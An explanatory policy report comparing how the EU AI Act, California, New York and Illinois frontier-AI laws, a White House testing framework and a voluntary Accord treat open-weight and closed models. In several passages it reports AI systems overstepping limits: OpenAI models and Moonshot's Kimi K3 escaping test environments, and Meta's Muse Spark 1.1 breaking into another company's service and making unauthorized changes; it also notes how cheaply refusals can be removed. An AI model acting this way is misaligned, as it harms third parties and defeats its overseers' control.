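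A distilled model can stay under the compute threshold because the compute used to train the original model does not count. If a company uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of a closed model that took 10^26, the new model falls under the threshold unless generating those outputs took much more compute, since the Commission counts the generation of training data that isn't public. The Commission could still designate the new model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to notice the model and assess its capabilities.

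### Carrying out the duties once the weights are public

Article 55 does not distinguish between ways of distributing a model, but some of its duties are much harder to carry out after a developer has published the weights.

Evaluation is the easiest requirement to reconcile with openness, because a developer can do it before release. The developer can also test what other people could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The Commission's guidelines imply that developers should do some of this testing. They excuse the original provider from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, because whoever makes those becomes responsible for them. But the original provider's risk assessment still seems to have to cover small modifications, including the removal of refusals.

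Mitigation is harder, because the Act expects it throughout the model's life and an open developer cannot change or withdraw downloaded copies. The developer therefore has to do nearly all of it before release. If a model would be acceptably safe only behind hosted filters, a strict reading of the duty would stop the developer from publishing the weights.

A provider must also track serious incidents and report relevant information about them. An open developer depends on users, hosting providers, researchers and the press to tell it what happened, so it could comply in good faith and still report far less than a closed developer.

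The cybersecurity duty matters much less once a model is published, because anyone can then download it. It still matters beforehand, since a theft would take away the developer's chance to withhold the model or release it in stages. The Commission's power to have a model recalled is also less effective after publication. A developer can take down its own download page, and hosting providers in the EU may stop selling access, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

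An open developer can thus satisfy Article 55 mainly through its work before release. What it can do afterwards depends partly on safeguards that remain effective once other people have the model. The Commission, and ultimately the Court, would decide how much pre-release work makes up for the lack of control after release.

### Four releases compared

Alibaba has released many of its smaller Qwen models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use. Such a model, trained with perhaps 5 × 10^23 FLOP, qualifies for the exemption if Alibaba also publishes the information on its architecture and use. Alibaba must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, but it does not need an EU representative. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP would normally fall outside these rules.

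If the same model's licence barred commercial use or capped monthly users, anybody could still download the weights, but the exemption would not apply. The developer would have to provide both sets of documents, and appoint a representative if it was based outside the EU. It would still not have to do safety testing, because the licence does not affect whether a model poses systemic risk.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is one of a wave of Chinese open models that rival the top American ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designated it, Moonshot would owe every duty in the right-hand column of the table, even under the most permissive licence. Moonshot would still be the provider if it uploaded the weights to a third-party site. The same threshold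 applies to Mistral Large 4, but Mistral is French, so it needs no EU representative.

A foreign developer could try to stay outside the Act by clearly barring use of its model in the EU. A company that then built the model into a product and sold that product in the EU would become the model's provider, and would be responsible for documenting a model it had not trained.

The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be its new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute, which means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 6 × 10^24. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 ×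 10^22 for any other.

The rule could apply to a company such as Anysphere, which built its coding model on one of Moonshot's, if it did enough further training and sold the result in Europe. A company that becomes the provider this way has to document only its own changes, but if the original was a systemic-risk model, it also takes on the systemic-risk duties. Further training can also push a smaller model over the systemic-risk threshold, because the Commission counts the compute already used to train it. For example, adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold of 10^25.

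Abliterating a model to remove its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the person who posts the result will almost never meet the one-third threshold. One could argue that this person still becomes a provider, because the model's systemic risk has changed significantly and the threshold is only indicative. However, in its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission describes the compute test as the specific condition for becoming a provider and presents the high threshold as a way to spare most people who adapt models. It also accepts in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

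### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks and have a model recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these powers. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

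A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of systemic-risk models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on open-weight models, refused to sign, PPC Land reported that July. Companies that do not sign have the same duties, but must explain how they meet them and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing may also reduce a fine. Chinese model developers did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories in August 2026, according to Huxiu.

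The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and notes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

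Some of the companies that received requests from the Commission may well publish open weights, because open developers must publish training summaries too. Arab48 reports that Chinese firms were among them. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not imply a breach. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL says it had found 39 summaries by 7 August and believed that about 20 were missing. Companies that build on other people's models can also complain to the AI Office through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A firm that uses an exempt open model has fewer grounds for complaint because its supplier owes it no documentation.

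The Commission has directed its public pressure over safety at closed developers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission sent requests after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). No fine, recall or formal evaluation of an open-weight provider had become public by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence of leniency towards open models, since the incidents happened at closed companies and the Commission had not announced a fine against those companies either.

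EU bodies are nevertheless studying open models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have been testing Chinese open-weight models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), relaying Politico. The Joint Research Centre describes its tests as scientific comparison, separate from enforcement. It runs the models on its own protected computers and did not negotiate special access with the developers. To examine a closed model in the same depth, a regulator needs the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

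A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027, and need not retrain the model if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The Commission counts later versions as the same model if the same provider builds them on the same large training run, so improved releases of an older open model appear to share the 2027 date.

In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Published weights help only partly, because they reveal how many parameters a model has but not how much data it was trained on, and training compute depends on both. The Commission can measure an open model's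 abilities itself and designate it on that basis, but to apply the 10^25 threshold it needs a truthful figure from the developer or a good estimate of its own.

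## Do US state laws treat open and closed developers differently?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety mandate for the most capable AI models. None of these laws has an open-weight exemption like the one in the EU AI Act, so a company that publishes its weights has almost the same duties on paper as one that sells access to a hosted model. Most open-weight models probably still fall outside these laws, mainly because they are trained with too little computing power to qualify. A stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers responsible for copies that other people had altered.

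### SB 1047 and altered copies

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill, SB 1047, as a stricter version of the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a year later. The bill's final text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, test for "critical harms" such as mass casualties or a $500 million attack on critical infrastructure, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

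Before training began, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text limited this to the training run and to copies "controlled by a developer", which excluded weights that other people had downloaded and the developer could not switch off. A company that had published its weights could have complied by stopping its own servers.

The duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm had no such limit. It applied to both a developer's model and "covered model derivatives", and the developer could not release the model if either posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning. The bill listed removing safeguards as one such alteration, so an abliterated copy would probably have counted as a derivative.

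The bill was less clear about fine-tuned copies. Read literally, its definition covered them only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap fine-tuning that can undo a model's refusals. The original developer still had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later changes, including fine-tuning. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. The computing cutoff is 30% of the main threshold, close to the one-third rule that the European Commission later adopted.

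The bill's duty of care was worded the same for open and closed developers, but it would have been harder for open developers to meet, because they would have had to satisfy themselves before release that strangers could not turn their models into something unreasonably dangerous. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote to lawmakers before the final vote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. He also objected that it relied on standards that did not exist. That objection still applied to the final text, which required reasonable care but did not define how safe an altered copy had to be.

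### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a model, publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments in that report, and must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1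 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The table draws on the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York's amended law in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
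| Rules specific to open weights | None | None | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the New York law in December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not have to retest the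 model.

None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety that a framework must reach. The developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, and the state can fine it for failing to follow them. The developer can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A closed developer that was losing customers to an open-weight rival could therefore lawfully lower its standards in this way. It would still have to produce transparency and incident reports.

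### How published weights fit the definitions

Several duties begin when a company "deploys" a model, which each law defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Users of a hosted service can't copy the model, so the definition seems broad enough to cover publishing weights as well as selling access.

Sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can give outside testers early access. Illinois extends this exception to sharing a model mainly for research. A company that published weights under a research-only licence might argue that it had not deployed the model in Illinois and owed no transparency report. The Illinois exception is the closest any of the three laws comes to an open-weight exemption. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a research-only licence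 disqualifies a model from the exemption.

New York also excludes academic research at its accredited universities and colleges, but few universities could afford to train a model above the threshold.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm that a developer's deployment of a model contributes to. Since deployment includes making a model available for modification, a large developer that publishes weights should probably assess what altered copies could do. But the laws do not mention derivatives, and they have no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

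All three laws let a developer exclude a risk from its assessment if the model only gives information that people can easily find elsewhere, but the other source cannot be a foundation model, the laws' term for a general-purpose AI model. A closed developer therefore cannot exclude a risk merely because a downloadable rival already provides the same information. The rule also limits open developers that justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond that of models already available.

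The duty to report one kind of critical safety incident depends more directly on how the company released the model. If someone steals a closed model's weights and the theft leads to an injury, the company must report the incident. If someone downloads an open model, removes its refusals and injures one person, the same clause probably does not apply, because the licence authorized both the download and the alteration. The company would have to report the injury only if it met another part of the definition, such as harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

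The laws require a company to describe how it protects its weights only if those weights are "unreleased." Publishing the weights therefore lawfully ends that duty and does not count as a security breach.

### One model released two ways

Suppose a US company with $5 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It could offer the model only through its own service or publish the weights. The table compares its duties in each case once all three laws are fully in force.

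| Duty | Where it applies | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | All three states | Can include hosted filters, monitoring and account bans | Must mostly use measures that still work on downloaded copies |
| Publish a transparency report with risk summaries | All three states | At release and at each substantial update | At release and for each new version from the company, but not for versions by other people |
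| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | Company can find them in its own records | Company usually has to hear of them from someone else |
| Explain how it secures unreleased weights | All three states | Continues while the weights stay private | Stops mattering for this model on publication |
| Summarize risks from its own internal use, normally every three months | All three states | Yes | Yes |
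| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois | Yes | Yes |
| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes |

None of these duties strictly requires a hosted service. Incident reporting comes closest to assuming one, because the deadlines start only when the company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. Hochul acknowledged the difficulty in a memo when she signed the original New York bill, writing that a report about a model altered by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law's reporting provisions do not include that wording, although a company can presumably still explain what it does not know.

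Now suppose the company publishes the weights, and someone removes the model's refusals and runs it as an agent that carries out a cyberattack without human supervision, causing $2 billion in damage. The company would probably have to report the attack once it learned of it. The laws do not make the company pay for the damage, though victims could still sue under other laws. If the company failed to file the reports, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million in each state, or $3 million in total, which is 0.06% of its annual revenue.

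The vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let California seek up to 10% of the training cost, or $20 million, for a first violation, plus damages. The state would have had to show that the company failed to take reasonable care over altered copies of its model, not just that an attack had happened. The bill would therefore have made publishing a model's weights much riskier for the company than current laws do.

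A cyberattack that a person directed throughout would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, because the laws include cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. However, they do cover expert-level help that a model gives to someone making a biological or chemical weapon.

### Why most open models fall outside the laws

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations. That figure is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the developer of an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have all the EU's systemic-risk duties but none under the three state laws. The developer of a closed model of the same size would also have no duties under the state laws.

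The California legislature deliberately excluded smaller models from SB 53, writing in the bill that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. An open-weight start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but had revenue of $50 million would still have to produce a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a framework or an audit. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up would face little penalty for failing to comply.

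New York's original bill could have covered more open models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it would have applied to any developer that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one. The amended law has no such test. None of the three laws mentions the computing power that another company used to train the original model or generate its outputs, so developers can use distillation to stay under the threshold, as they can in the EU.

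The state laws mostly don't cover people who alter open-weight models either. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the Illinois definition seems to work the same way. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law either.

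Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, even if it is based abroad. On that reading, Alibaba, whose group revenue is far above $500 million, would be a large frontier developer if one of its Qwen models passed 10^26 operations.

Enforcing the law against such a company would be harder. A state attorney general can sue but may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no US assets. A fine would be easier to collect from the US hosting provider that sells access to the model, but the provider has no duties under these laws.

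For now, the size tests therefore explain more of the gap than geography does. That may change. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and some of these will presumably have open weights. Foreign developers would then have formal legal duties, and enforcement would matter more. But if developers keep getting more ability out of less computing power, capable open models could remain below the threshold.

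As in the EU, outsiders cannot easily check a developer's training compute, and therefore which developers the laws cover. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them, along with input from the open-source community. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that register, which should show whether any foreign makers of open-weight models accept that the laws apply to them.

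### The Massachusetts bills

Massachusetts legislators have considered stricter rules for closed and open developers alike. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic endorsed a version of a frontier safety bill in the summer of 2026 that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI later endorsed a weaker version with neither provision. Both companies have warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, but the differences Axios describes between the two versions do not concern open weights.

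The proposal moved into a larger economic development bill. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would put the frontier rules in a new chapter of state law. The chapter uses terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which suggests that its drafters followed the other states and that the rules would also apply regardless of how a company releases its model.

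By September, the Massachusetts bill called for independent evaluations every four months, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI wrote to the legislators in August asking them to copy Illinois instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* also lists Google as an opponent. In early September, a conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions of a bill, had not yet decided whether to keep the evaluation requirement.

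Repeated testing could reveal dangers that appear as people find better ways to use a model, and outside evaluators can easily test published weights. But only a closed developer could respond to a bad result by changing or withdrawing the model for every user.

If the rules used the same size thresholds as the other states, large closed developers would pay for testing several times a year while smaller open-weight competitors would avoid that cost. Congress could still change what states can require. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reworked federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only less stringent state AI laws.

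## Why did the White House leave open models out of its pre-release testing?

The federal government has no equivalent of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. President Trump ordered the scheme in June 2026, and his officials described it to AI companies on 4 August. Trump's order does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The exclusion of open models comes from the unpublished framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. The White House had not commented on the exclusion when Tech Brew covered it, so most of the explanations come from outside commentators.

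### What the June order set up

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

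The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the partners do, and the public release may come later still. Early access is supposed to help protect critical infrastructure. A water company, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers get the same model.

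Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new model. "Publishing" presumably includes putting weights online. The clause limits only what officials can do under this part of the order, so Congress could still require a licence.

The order does not mention open models, closed models, or weights. It defines a covered model only by cyber capability, so an open-weight model could qualify. Its 30-day access would also work for such a model, because the weights stay private until the developer publishes them.

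### What officials told companies on 4 August

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House briefing. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework also includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

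Other news organisations reported much the same. Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the testing covers closed American models with leading scores on hacking and cybersecurity benchmarks (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people, but no account contradicts the exclusion.

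Officials from several agencies conduct the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. A company that takes part must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and its own employees have limited access during the review.

Three sources told Axios that the White House planned to share the details of its testing framework only with participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). People briefed on it said it had no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk. On 12 August, Campus Technology reported that officials were still working on testing standards and on the roles of CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (*White House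 Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, accepts that the benchmark may need to be classified but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works. Another policy researcher, Sam Hammond, has requested a copy of the framework under freedom of information law. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how the framework treats a developer that sells a model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later.

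### How voluntary the testing is

A White House official said in July that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But companies had reason to doubt they could safely ignore the government. In June, the Commerce Department had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials completed the framework. Industry executives told him that skipping a review would be risky, especially if safety problems were found afterwards.

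For this reason, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the framework voluntary in name only. MacCarthy, an adjunct professor of technology policy at Georgetown University, wants testing to be mandatory. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, similarly calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If they are right, the framework puts some of the pressure of a mandate on closed developers and none on open ones. The pressure falls mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are most likely to count as state of the art.

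Some open-weight developers worry that the exclusion will lead customers to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and they don't know whether they could submit their own models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In the pricing model, if some buyers value federal review, safeguards become a benefit to them and a closed developer can charge more. Banks and hospitals might well be among those buyers. So far, nobody has shown that customers have switched because of the exclusion.

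### Competition and China

The administration probably excluded open models in part to avoid slowing American open-weight developers. In the Axios article *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the administration seems more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition.

MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign defended open models against export controls and other restrictions that officials had suggested for Chinese open models in response to alleged distillation of American models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing. The timing fits MacCarthy's explanation but does not prove it.

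The industry mostly argued against a ban. A letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August acknowledges that open weights carry risks but argues that they shouldn't be banned because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but he says the campaign "overshot its mark" because the arguments against a ban don't justify exempting open models from safety checks.

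The independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that large companies can afford months of legal and compliance costs but smaller American developers cannot, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release. However, he is arguing against mandatory testing. A voluntary review of up to 30 days would cost much less, and according to Axios' sources, many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework.

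Competition is a better reason for the exclusion, because the testing is voluntary. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies wanting to cooperate with the US government. Including open models would have slowed American developers such as Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, but probably not the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would also give American negotiators something to trade in AI safety talks with China. That would need a mandate, which this part of the order does not authorize.

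### Whether testing an open model is worthwhile

Oktenli also argues that open and closed models have different life cycles. A government reviewer can examine a closed model as a single product, but users of published weights soon produce thousands of variants. A test of the original could be out of date within days, he argues, yet still leave users thinking the government had approved the model.

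Tech Brew suggests that reviewing open models would be ineffective because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy does not accept that as a reason to treat open models differently, and notes that they also pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use, without tampering. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

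The objection that safeguards can be removed is weaker than it looks, because the June order directs officials to measure cyber capability. Removing a model's refusals leaves most of that capability intact, and testers can disable the refusals before measuring it. Fine-tuning and better tools can add capability, as Oktenli says, but attackers can always use the original file, so the test still shows the minimum capability they will have.

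Early access for defenders, which Z.AI arranged for GLM-5.3, may be more useful for an open model, since the developer cannot withdraw the model after release. Responding to a bad test result is harder, because an open developer has to act before release by training the model further, delaying it or keeping the weights private. Under the order, the government cannot require any of these steps.

Oktenli proposes that open developers publish reproducible evaluations, details of their training, and a digital fingerprint identifying the exact version they tested. He would focus government testing on high-risk systems in use, including their tools and permissions, because a model connected to live networks can do more harm than a file in a repository. He argues that capability should trigger scrutiny, which was the order's test until the framework also required models to be closed.

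### Muse Spark, closed and then open

Meta has sold closed models and published weights in the same product line, so its releases show where the exclusion applies. On 9 July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, through its API. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the outside testing company Irregular gave the model access to the internet. According to Nolan, the model then found a vulnerability in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. Irregular blamed a misconfigured test environment and said the model had not escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off space for running software. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after the launch.

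When MacCarthy wrote about the incident, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argued that it made no sense to excuse 1.2 from the testing that 1.1 should undergo just because people could download it. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* shows that Meta first offered 1.2 as a hosted service with closed weights. On 15 October Meta published the weights as Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the same version.

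| Release | Weights | What the framework, as reported, would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Nothing at its launch, which came before the framework. For a similar model now, voluntary review if it is state of the art and a national security risk |
| Muse Spark 1.2, hosted | Closed | Voluntary review on the same conditions |
| Muse Spark Open | Published | Nothing |

The exclusion may have made little practical difference to Meta. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were ahead. The framework also covers access before release, and there is no sign that it would have prevented Irregular's mistake. Still, the Meta case supports MacCarthy's argument about consistency, because breaking into a live service is close to what the classified benchmark is supposed to measure, and a model's ability to do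 it does not depend on where its weights are stored.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company gave the model extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and concluded that the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the model before the report was published. The announcement does not mention a government test, though Meta may have arranged one privately.

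The model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so some users can run it without a hosting provider. Meta's licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, terms like these would probably disqualify Meta from the EU's open-source exemption. Nothing reported about the White House exclusion suggests that it sets similar conditions on licences.

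### Whether the exclusion lasted

At the August briefing, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's (2026) Daily Signal report, *SCOOP*. Campus Technology argued a week later that the distinction between open and closed models would be harder to defend if open models approached the cyber capabilities of the best closed ones.

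No extension of the testing to open models had become public by early December 2026. Muse Spark Open would have been an obvious occasion for one, since Meta presented it as the most capable American open-weight model. But officials could add open models to an unpublished framework without announcing it, so the lack of news is only moderate evidence that they are still left out.

### What the September Accord asks of companies that publish weights

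On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, voluntary and legally unenforceable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems
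- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* do not distinguish open from closed models. At least four of the signatories (Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google) have published model weights, so the Accord applies to some open-weight developers that the August framework does not cover.

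For these companies, the pledge makes most sense before publication. Meta can monitor a model during training and internal use, and an auditor can check that it does. Meta can also monitor the version it hosts, but not the copies people download. It is unclear from the quoted text whether "deployment" includes copies that other people run. If it does, a company that publishes weights cannot keep its promise that its models will not break into other systems. Otherwise, the promise stops applying to each copy that leaves the company's servers.

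The Accord also does not specify how good the audits must be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. An auditor could therefore examine or ignore what happens to a model after its developer publishes it.

Reuters reported that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have their board committees meet by then. None of the reported milestones mentions open weights. Meta published Muse Spark Open about two weeks after signing the Accord and more than two months before the first deadline, so the Accord did not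 require an outside audit before that release.

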